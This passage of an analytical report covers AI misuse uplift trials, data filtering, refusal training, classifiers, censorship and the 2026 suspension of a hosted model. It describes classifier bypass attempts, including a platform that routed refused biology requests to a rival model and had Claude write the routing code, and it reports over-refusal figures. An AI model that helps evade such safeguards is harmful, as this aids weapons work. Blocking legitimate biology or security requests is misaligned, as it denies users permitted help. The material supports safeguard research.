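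That reassurance did not last long. The same RAND follow-up compared people against AI agents, which carry out a series of steps themselves rather than advising a person. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that the AI available in April 2026, three months after the trial ended, made offensive hacking possible for far more people than the models of 2025 had, including people with no special expertise. In Vaccaro and colleagues' terms, the model's performance alone had become more informative than that of a novice using it. If an agent can finish an intrusion unaided, novices' difficulty in following advice no longer matters much. Laboratory work, however, still requires a person, or a machine that can replace one, to carry out the physical steps.

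Results also vary within computer security. EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025) summarises a study of reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Novices with AI understood programs about as well as experts, but AI was least useful for detecting vulnerabilities, where false alarms misled people. Defenders also use reverse engineering, so making it easier does not obviously favour attackers.

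### Skilled users, teams and newer models

Nearly all of this evidence concerns novices working alone. A trained virologist might gain less from a model because they have less to learn, or more because they can ask better questions and notice bad answers. Hong and colleagues think the second possibility could explain why trained researchers have reported good results with AI assistants. Commey's model of withholding requires an estimate of how useful an AI model is to sophisticated adversaries, and these trials provide almost no data for one. Some of the misuse cases Anthropic has reported involve skilled attackers, but there is no comparison group.

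Evidence on teams is also thin. Gupta and colleagues cite an earlier RAND experiment that assigned 15 teams to plan biological attacks with or without a model. It found no significant difference, but it used models from summer 2023.

Long projects are another gap in the evidence. The eight-week trial by Hong and colleagues was long for an experiment but short compared with a weapons programme. They supplied the laboratory and materials, and did not ask participants to combine the tasks into one continuous project. Small gains could build up over such a project. If a model made each of three independent steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, completing all three would become about 2.7 times as likely. But if nearly everyone fails at one step and the model does not help with it, gains on the other steps would add little to the chance of completing the project.

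Models also change faster than anyone can run trials on people. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to predict a new model's uplift from its scores on standard tests, and keeping human trials for spot checks and worrying predictions. Such predictions may be unreliable, because models that beat experts on written biology tests barely helped novices in the laboratory. Calibrating a prediction would take several laboratory trials, and by November 2026 Reflection AI described its own as being at an early stage.

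### Reasons for publishing the results

Anyone who publishes an uplift trial risks telling attackers which tools to try. Zhang and colleagues call their finding an attention hazard, in Bostrom's sense. They published it because hiding it would have hampered work on safeguards and access controls, but they left out operational detail. Hong and colleagues asked an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security to assess the risks, and the board authorised publication. Two of the trial's funders each had a seat on the board, and one of them was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Reflection AI's advisers left several key steps out of their scoring guide so that it would not help attackers.

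These reasons support publishing overall success rates, from which an attacker would learn very little about how to succeed. But a reassuring result is easier to approve than an alarming one, and if boards released only the reassuring ones, the public record would understate uplift. As a partial remedy, Vaccaro and colleagues propose that national AI safety institutes register the plans for sensitive trials in advance and keep them in access-controlled archives. An institute would then at least know when a registered trial had produced no published result.

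## Tests of restrictions built into AI models

If trials show that a model gives dangerous uplift, its developer can still release it with the dangerous capability restricted. Amazon did this after its unreleased model helped novices write better radiological plans. Developers can restrict the text a model learns from or the behaviour it acquires in later training. They can also add classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen requests and answers.

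| Where the restriction sits | What it removes | What remains | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Hazardous texts, before the model learns from them | General knowledge, and the ability to use hazardous text that someone supplies | Some harmless text goes too, and changing the filter means training again |
| Trained behaviour | The readiness to answer certain requests | The knowledge itself | Refusals of legitimate requests that look similar |
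| Classifiers | Particular requests and answers | The knowledge and the readiness to use it | Extra computing and mistaken blocks |

### Leaving hazardous text out of the training data

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict vast amounts of text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters with and without texts on hazardous biology. They identified these texts with a list of technical terms from relevant scientific papers. The strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two of the terms, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main training stage. Milder filters checked these documents again with a small classifier. Even with the classifier, filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training.

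The researchers then tested the models on harmless public questions about dual-use biology, as a proxy for more dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer would have scored 46 per cent on the original test, so they removed questions that models could guess from the options alone. On the remaining multiple-choice questions, the unfiltered model scored 43.0 per cent and the strictly filtered one 35.4 per cent, where guessing would give 25. In a harder version that never showed the models the options side by side, the unfiltered model scored 36.3 per cent and the strictly filtered one 24.4 per cent, no better than chance.

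Filtering hardly changed the models' general ability. Their average score on four tests of knowledge and reasoning was 56.1 per cent without filtering and 55.5 per cent with the strictest filter, and the milder filters raised it slightly. But these were small models that knew little hazardous biology to begin with, so the result may not hold for the largest models.

Anthropic's test had a weaker effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then compared pairs of filtered and unfiltered models trained on equal numbers of documents. Filtering reduced accuracy on hazardous multiple-choice questions from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, while scores on prose, code and general knowledge did not fall significantly. Chen and colleagues call this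 a 33 per cent reduction, measured against the 8.7 points by which the unfiltered model beat guessing.

They also found that a filter's test score can be misleading. The classifier that did best on artificial test documents made results slightly worse when they added it to the filter for real pretraining text. A newer method filters individual tokens (words or parts of words) instead of whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that this is cost-effective and does not need perfectly labelled data.

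The main limit of filtering is that a model can still use information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a scientific abstract containing the answer, the filtered models did well on hazardous questions too. A model that can search the web could find such a passage itself. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the user could run the same search, so the model would add little. This holds for a simple fact, but a novice may need the model to explain the results. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution, and expects it to stop working as models become more capable.

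This limit can be useful for a hosted model. The provider could leave dual-use biology out of the model and connect it to a database of that knowledge only for trusted users, which would be a form of managed access.

Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on attitudes. Other researchers found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to push into producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a few documents, whereas a model can learn to be abusive without any particular document. A filter might therefore keep a model from learning the toxin recipe, but it would probably not stop the model from writing a version of the poisoned-water doctrine.

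### Training a model to refuse

After pretraining, developers train a model to behave as they want. People may rate its answers, or another model may judge them against written principles, and developers then make the preferred answers more likely. This is how most models learn to decline a request for a toxin recipe. This training costs far less than repeating pretraining, but it leaves the knowledge in the model. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, most of the novices who had access to models showed no sign of difficulty getting past such safeguards.

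Some methods try to disrupt knowledge the model already has. One of them, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of hazardous text. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, it stopped models from using a hazardous passage supplied with the question, which filtering could not do. But its effect wore off quickly under further training, even on harmless text, which matters most for models that anyone can download. Filtering held up much better under such training, and the two methods together generally did better than either alone.

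### Screening requests and answers

Classifiers check a model's inputs and outputs without changing the model itself. Anthropic trains its classifiers on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what to allow. The rules permit help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which introduced the method, found that training on examples of harmless topics made the classifiers more than 40 per cent more robust, apparently by clarifying the boundary between allowed and prohibited content.

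According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version of the classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to get round the safeguards from 86 to 4.4 per cent. It also raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7 per cent.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system that needs less computing. A simple probe monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation and sends suspicious cases, about 5.5 per cent of traffic, to a stronger classifier that examines the request and the answer together. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05 per cent of requests to be refused. Anthropic says the system adds about 1 per cent to the computing required.

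Anthropic presents the lower refusal rate as an 87 per cent improvement on the original 0.38 per cent. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for comparison, it refused only 0.073 per cent of traffic. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from something other than the new design, such as the developers' choice of blocking threshold.

No safeguard of this kind is unbreakable, and determined people have defeated earlier ones. Paid testers made about 198,000 attempts on the new system and found one serious weakness, meaning an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. No attack worked on all eight. The older design had 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, testers would expect to find between three and four in 198,000 attempts, and would find one or none about 12 per cent of the time by chance. This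 calculation wrongly assumes the attempts were independent, but it shows that the evidence for greater robustness is weaker than the evidence for lower cost.

### Why most blocked requests are legitimate

Even a very accurate classifier mostly blocks innocent people if attackers are rare. Suppose 100 of a million requests are malicious, and a classifier catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly blocks 0.4 per cent of the rest, which are close to the rates for Anthropic's first version. It would block 95 malicious requests and about 4,000 innocent ones.

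| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Legitimate requests | about 4,000 | about 995,900 | 999,900 |

About 95 of 4,095 blocks are correct, or roughly 2 per cent. Catching all 100 malicious requests would hardly change that share. Cutting mistaken blocks to 0.05 per cent of legitimate requests, or about 500, would raise it to about 16 per cent. Even then, if a provider banned every user whose request it blocked, about five in six bans would be mistaken.

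The classifier may still be worth using. If a single malicious request could lead to thousands of deaths, stopping 95 such requests may justify 4,000 mistaken refusals. But the refusals would achieve very little if the malicious users could get the same answer from a rival model.

The average error rate also doesn't show which users are wrongly blocked. If biologists send 10,000 of the million requests and receive all 4,000 mistaken blocks, the overall error rate is 0.4 per cent, but the biologists lose 40 per cent of their requests.

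### Biologists and security staff

The restrictions on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, launched in June 2026, affected some users much more than others. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the model's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy its abilities into a competing model. When a classifier detects such a request, a less capable model answers and the user is told. This happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. But the company had deliberately set the model to use this fallback for most requests about biology and chemistry, so biologists encountered it far more often than the average user.

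Anthropic narrowed the biology rules in August after consulting experts inside and outside the company. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 per cent in the company's own testing. Users can now get more help with laboratory results, symptoms and coursework. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger fallbacks, and Anthropic acknowledges that the model "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". The 85 per cent figure is relative, so it does not show how many of a working biologist's requests still trigger fallbacks.

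Anthropic defends this on the grounds that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the model's release for everyone by weeks or months. It also argues that dangerous and beneficial biology can look the same. Making a live vaccine, for instance, requires growing the pathogen it protects against.

*BioFirewall* (2026) measures over-refusal more directly, by testing how AI models screen biological sequences for danger. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 82.8 per cent of the toxin sequences, but also with 37.6 per cent of the harmless ones. If one sequence in a thousand were a toxin, only about two in every thousand refusals would involve a toxin. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, never refused to engage but let every toxin sequence through, so a low refusal rate does not by itself show good judgement. The only sequence the smaller model rejected was a harmless one in which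 it mistook two valid letters for errors.

Security staff have a similar problem because their work is also dual use, but there are few public measurements of how often classifiers block them. Anthropic acknowledges that the cyber classifiers on Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, still block some harmless uses, though less often than Fable 5's did at launch. The company made them more likely to intervene than the classifiers on the less capable Opus 5 because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking. Loosening them also carries a risk, and a claim that someone had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards led to that model's temporary suspension.

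### The same methods in a censor's hands

A method that stops a model from explaining how to make a toxin can also stop it from explaining what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. In *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue that every improvement in safeguards is therefore dual use. Filtering training data takes the most money and expertise, but it changes a model most deeply. Later training costs less and has a lasting effect, though others can undo it. Classifiers and hidden instructions to the model are the easiest to add, and a company can change them immediately without retraining the model.

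Chinese AI companies filter training data for political keywords. China's internet regulator reportedly requires them to prepare between 5,000 and 10,000 prompts that a model must decline, about half of them concerning political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Journalists also watched one Chinese model, Yi-large, display an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal.

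Private owners can use the same methods. After Elon Musk publicly objected to some answers from his company's chatbot, Grok, its later answers shifted towards his views, apparently because of changes to its hidden instructions. Some of those changes also led it to praise Hitler.

Ball and Hackemann cite studies and news reports describing how DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot, two chatbots already in use, systematically refuse to discuss subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre and amplify the Chinese Communist Party's positions on others, such as Taiwan. They give no refusal rates, and they note that existing tests of censorship mostly cover narrow topics, such as Chinese censorship or facts about historical figures. Counting refusals would also miss distorted or biased answers, which they call manipulation and consider a subtler danger than censorship.

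Governments that can ban a foreign model, as China does, still have a reason to use these methods, because a ban is easy to see. The Instagram block of 2014 led millions of people to use tools to bypass it. A chatbot that omits one massacre but answers everything else well gives its users much less reason to look elsewhere. The students in Chen and Yang's Beijing experiment mostly ignored censored news even when they had free access to it.

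### Telling a safeguard from censorship

Ball and Hackemann do not want safety research to stop, because unprotected models can help criminals and harm vulnerable users. The best reply to their worry is that developers can restrict models in ways outsiders can check. If a developer publishes its rules, readers can see whether they forbid nerve agents or criticism of a president. Anthropic's original classifier paper includes an example of such rules. If the rules are narrow, a refusal to discuss history is plainly a fault or an abuse. Independent auditors can then test whether the model follows the published rules and no others.

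However, a restriction's scope can widen for honest reasons. Anthropic's earlier classifiers blocked a small set of questions about biological weapons, while Fable 5's blocked nearly all biology questions at launch. Anthropic's rule against copying the model may keep dangerous abilities from spreading, but it also protects the company from competitors. Ball and Hackemann consider a restriction misused when it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot see or challenge it. Telling users when a fallback occurs partly addresses that concern, and an outside audit of the reasons for the restrictions would address more of it.

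Data filters are harder to check. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about their training data, partly for competitive reasons and partly because of copyright (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*, 2025). Ball and Hackemann propose that companies disclose their data and methods at least to independent auditors.

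Disclosure to a regulator does not protect users when the government is the censor. Ball and Hackemann therefore want tests of political bias and missing information that anyone can run without the company's help, and enough competing models for users to compare answers. Testers can count refusals fairly easily. They will have more trouble detecting a filter on the training data, because a model that has never learned of an event may give a thin or mistaken answer instead of refusing. Censored training data can also affect models whose developers never intended to restrict them. Ball and Hackemann cite studies in which Western models gave censored answers when questioned in simplified Chinese, because the Chinese text available for training had already passed through the Chinese government's controls.

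## Records of hosted AI models held back, filtered or suspended

A developer that keeps a model on its own computers can filter the model's output, decide who can use the model, and change that decision later. OpenAI made the first widely debated decision to limit access in February 2019, when it announced the text generator GPT-2 but withheld the full version.

### GPT-2 and nine months of delay

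GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse and spam. It published a much smaller version and withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. It called this an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to give people time to discuss the consequences.

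The company then released the model in stages, as Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues describe in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). The first version had 124 million parameters by the company's later count. A version with 355 million followed in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November. Selected research groups studied the larger versions before their public release.

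VentureBeat reported that critics, including François Chollet, who created a popular machine-learning library, called the decision fear-mongering and a publicity stunt. In The Gradient's *OpenAI*, the researcher Hugh Zhang took the danger more seriously but thought secrecy was the wrong remedy. He argued that society has to restrict destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, but that publicity is the best defence against deceptive ones, such as faked photographs, because deception loses most of its power once people know it is possible. His example was Photoshop, which almost anyone can use and which has done little harm because everyone has heard of it.

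This is close to the difference between a toxin recipe and the poisoned-water doctrine, and it is a good argument for telling the public what text generators can do. It is a weaker argument for publishing the weights, since people can learn what a generator can do without having them. General suspicion also has a downside, as the experiments in which fact-checks made people doubt true statements showed.

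Jeremy Howard had helped develop the methods behind such models. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Howard (2019) estimated that copying GPT-2 would cost at most about $100,000 and take at least a couple of months, which would give everyone some time to prepare. But he worried that a foreign government running a disinformation campaign could easily pay for a copy, while many of the small groups that might build defences could not. Commey later modelled much the same concern mathematically. Howard could not decide whether OpenAI should release the model.

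By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so the delay lasted partly because others cooperated. *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (Crootof, 2019) describes how Connor Leahy, a self-described "curious hacker", reproduced the full model and planned to publish it, then held it back to help establish a norm. Several laboratories also withheld their larger models. Szilard's physicists had relied on similar voluntary cooperation in 1940, though the war encouraged it.

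OpenAI's partners learned more about the problem during the delay, but it did not produce a reliable defence. Researchers at Cornell found that readers rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the version already public, so the last release added little. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but the company had estimated that a working system would need at least 99.9 per cent.

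When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. The delay may have prevented misuse, or the model's text may have been too incoherent to be worth misusing. According to MIT Technology Review, the company concluded that staged release and research partnerships were worth repeating.

Jack Clark, who helped make the decision, looked back on it in his newsletter (Clark (2024), in *Import AI 375*). He still thought the risks had been real, but that people who forecast AI risks have a poor record of predicting their timing and severity. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, points out that by then anyone could train a comparable model for about $20.

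### Mythos Preview and Astra for selected defenders

In early April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose danger was easier to demonstrate because it is very good at finding flaws in software. The company gave it only to selected defenders, through a scheme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic named eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

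The partners used the model to scan their own code and open-source projects. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June, when the company announced that about 150 more organisations would join. This is the best public evidence that a defender-first window can be useful. But the count is Anthropic's own and covers flaws found, whereas Commey's formula includes only fixes that defenders have installed. The launch partners were also mostly very large companies, which can install patches faster than a small hospital.

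Anthropic expected the advantage to be short-lived, writing at the launch that such capabilities would soon spread, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely. The programmer Simon Willison noted at the time that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 already had a strong reputation for finding vulnerabilities and that stronger OpenAI models were on the way.

In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "Critical" for cyber risk, the highest level in its own safety framework. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had appeared about five months earlier, but the two companies' labels are not a direct comparison, so this is only a rough estimate of how long Anthropic's lead lasted. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI released a public version, which refuses advanced hacking requests, and said that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions. If the safeguards hold, most customers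 get the same model without its most dangerous skill.

Anthropic had tried that approach in June, and a dispute over whether its safeguards held led the US government to intervene.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model as two products. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the general public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, the company received an export-control directive in which the US Commerce Department ordered it to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

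Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone. Its older models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the directive as the first known use of American export controls against a specific frontier model.

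In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, Anthropic said that the government's letter cited national security without giving specifics, and that the company had received only verbal evidence. It understood that officials had heard of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later identified the source as a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

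Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that several less capable models had also found them in its tests, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It said every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers almost no extra help, and foreigners who lost access to Fable 5 could have done the same work with Kimi K2.7.

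Anthropic also explained why a bypass might be harmless. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably innocent, so that fewer dangerous ones slip through, and it made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A user who gets past the outer edge of the margin may reach only routine defensive work, such as finding and fixing bugs. A universal bypass, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour, is much more serious. Anthropic said nobody had found one for Fable 5, despite thousands of hours of testing by its own staff, the US and British governments and private firms.

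These claims come from Anthropic, which wanted its product back. Its first statement said only that flaws had been found, and it did not mention the exploit code until the account it published 18 days later. Still, Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the department that issued the order, tested the old and new safeguards and judged both extraordinarily strong.

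Officials had a reasonable case for a short suspension. They had a report of a bypass in a model three days old, could not be sure how far it extended, and could later reverse a suspension, whereas the harm from a large cyberattack might be permanent. But this does not explain why the order left Americans free to use the model, since an American criminal could exploit the safeguards as easily as a foreign one if they had failed. The order also cut off foreign defenders who had done nothing wrong.

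Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It objected to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people over a narrow bypass, and said that the same standard would stop nearly every new model in the industry. Security staff had a practical reason to agree, because Anthropic described the forbidden technique as reading code and repairing its flaws, which is their daily work.

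### Whether a reply from a model is an export

The order's legal basis was doubtful too. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, analyses the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. Commerce had used an "is informed" requirement, a confidential notice telling one company that it now needs a licence to export something. The notice relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence uses in a few countries, including Russia and China. But the notice covered nearly everyone who was not an American citizen or lawful resident, and it did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

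The essay focuses on what Anthropic was supposedly exporting. Under American law, the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil counts as an export to that person's home country. An employee who handles a model's weights probably receives the technology, but a customer sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights, design or source code. The department said in its 2016 guidance that potential access to technology alone is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

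The government's best reply is that access to a model can leak some of the technology through distillation, in which someone asks the model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese laboratories do this, and in September 2026 it reported new campaigns by seven of them. It says that distillation can transfer dangerous abilities even when the copied conversations hardly mention them, and that the safeguards do not transfer.

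The essay answers with an analogy from the same regulations. Programmers write software as readable source code, which is translated into object code that computers can run but people can hardly read. A skilled engineer can sometimes recover source code from object code, but the rules do not count giving someone object code as a release. The essay argues that since the possibility of this laborious recovery does not create an export, the possibility of distillation should not either.

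Other legal routes looked no easier. Commerce could have put the models on its list of controlled items, but the category that would have covered model weights came from a rule that the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025. The Treasury's sanctions powers cover some cloud services, but Congress has barred their use against "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The export rules also exempt widely published software. The company Legion Legaltech raised several of these points in a lawsuit on 23 June.

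The government lifted the controls a week later, so the dispute did little to settle the law. It also did not test how the First Amendment applies when a government cuts off access to a hosted model, a question that *Garcia v. Character Technologies* had also left open.

### What was agreed

On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, nearly three weeks after the shutdown. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Fortune (2026) summarised his post as being about alignment with US interests. Lutnick does not explain in either account what had been dangerous on 12 June but was safe by the end of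 the month.

The main technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, and passes them to the weaker Opus 4.8. The newsletter article *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that within days some users complained that the model had become worse at coding tasks and refused basic questions in biology. If the bypass gave no uplift, the new classifier made the product worse with little gain in safety.

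Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious bypasses, and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a common scale for how serious a bypass is. The draft has four criteria:

- how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker models
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
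- how little skill and effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily other people can find or obtain it

The first criterion measures uplift, and the Amazon bypass would score very low on it if Anthropic's tests are right. With such a scale, both sides could have argued in June about more than general assurances. But the companies drafting the scale would have their own products rated on it, so a regulator would need to run the tests independently.

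Outside commentators mostly objected to the lack of a procedure. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the biggest lesson of the affair. *Fable's Return and Fallout* advocates a fair, stable and transparent process, and warns that regulation could leave only a few companies able to release models. It comes from a company founded by Andrew Ng and discloses that he sits on Amazon's board.

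### Five biological cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It deals with hacking, propaganda, surveillance, fraud and weapons, and includes five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. The report is the company's own account of its users, based on records that outsiders cannot inspect.

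| Research | What the filters did | What Claude contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Blocked the grant application | Later edited research documents and wrote code for the service the scientists used |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Kept the work off stronger models | Data analysis, study design and editing, by two of the company's weakest models |
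| Genes that let relatives of smallpox disable the immune system | Let the request through | A complete grant application in about an hour |
| Venom molecules, for painkillers but also with paralysing targets | Largely let the work through | Help with a catalogue and a system for designing new molecules |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Largely let the work through | Help with the research and with progress reports |

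The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they meant harm. The smallpox-related application proposed weakening a virus. But some details looked suspicious. The chikungunya application described civilian researchers but placed the work at a military institute, and the toxin researcher told Claude to describe the substances vaguely in official reports. Anthropic adds that even the scientists may not know a programme's purpose. Thousands worked for the Soviet Union's germ-weapons organisation, most of them believing that their research was basic or defensive.

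Others were less careful about intent. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before publication, said the report contained "chilling examples" of state-sponsored weapons developers using AI. The published evidence does not establish that the users were state-sponsored weapons developers. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* makes an equally strong claim in its headline, but quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, calling the situation "incredibly nuanced".

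The filters worked best on the kind of research they were designed to stop. They blocked the chikungunya application, and the bird-flu researcher, who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, got only help that Anthropic considers mostly clerical. They did little to stop the work on venoms and toxins, because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons of mass destruction, and these users were experts working on new compounds. Anthropic concludes that no classifier can determine an expert's intentions, and that the only safe way to offer advanced biology is to limit it to vetted users. This approach, known as managed access, could also address the complaints of biologists whom Fable 5 turns away.

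Blocking a request did not always stop the work. The chikungunya scientists used an intermediary platform that served dozens of life scientists and hid their locations. Its developers used a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse. They also wrote an automatic test that failed if a sensitive request reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code, which the developers had described to it as a remedy for over-refusal. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator returned within days under new identities, and the research continued.

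Both replacement models were substitutes in Commey's sense. The bird-flu researcher ended up with a weaker model, which probably reduced the danger. The chikungunya scientists used a rival company's model, but Anthropic does not say how capable it was, so it is unclear whether using it reduced the danger.

The report names some of the viruses but withholds the institutions, the countries, and the specific agents and techniques. Anthropic says that identifying the scientists could expose them to harm. Without these details, other virologists cannot judge whether the work was as worrying as the company thinks. Anthropic has some interest in the work being seen as worrying, since the cases support its safeguards and its policy of refusing service to certain countries. It says it banned the accounts in the last two cases for breaking that policy, so those bans do not show that the research was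 dangerous.

### What a provider can see and take back

Anthropic used its logs to connect thousands of messages that looked harmless individually, then warned other companies and governments about what it found. Logs can also help clear people of suspicion. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to state institutions in adversary countries, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

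This monitoring reduces users' privacy somewhat. The chikungunya platform hid its content by using a service that keeps no records of customers' requests. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for Fable 5 to investigate bypasses, and acknowledges that the change has real downsides with its customers.

A provider can also correct a hosted model for all users at once, as Anthropic did with the new classifier in under three weeks, or withdraw it in an evening. But it cannot take back what the model has already produced. The September report describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. Anthropic blocked many of the requests and banned the accounts, but by then the group had test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and built simulation tools that work offline. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system covering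 about 25 million SIM cards. The system runs on local models, so closing his account did not affect it.

The value of being able to withdraw a model depends on the judgement of the people who use that power. In June every customer in the world lost access to Fable 5 because of a confidential letter that gave no technical explanation. A hospital or software maintainer that relied on the model for its defences would have lost them. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every tool that might call the suspended models, including systems that switch to the newest version automatically.

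Foreign governments may conclude that they need models no American official can switch off. *Fable's Return and Fallout* predicts that some countries will develop their own or turn to less restrictive suppliers, which would make the next American restriction less effective. Officials may also get used to approving models. Clark warned in 2024 that governments seldom give up a power once they have it. OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to the public in July only after a preview that the US government required.

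## Records of AI models released for anyone to download

The order that shut down Claude Fable 5 worked within hours because one company ran the model. In the summer of 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of a rival model, Kimi K3. No government can shut down Kimi K3 the same way, because nobody controls all the copies.

### What publication changes

A developer publishes a model by uploading its weights to a public site such as Hugging Face, the main library of downloadable models. The developer can delete them, but other people will have copied them and can upload them again. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue that existing rules are not equipped for models that nobody can withdraw.

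A leak can also make a model available for anyone to download. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models only to approved researchers. Within about a week someone had posted them on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the weights stayed in circulation.

When someone runs a downloaded model on their own machine, the developer receives no requests, so it has no logs to search and no account to close. Anthropic found the chikungunya research by examining its users' activity, but Moonshot would have no way to detect the same work on a downloaded copy of Kimi K3. Users can also remove a downloaded model's safeguards. A court can order one operator to stop, but the order does not affect anyone else's copy.

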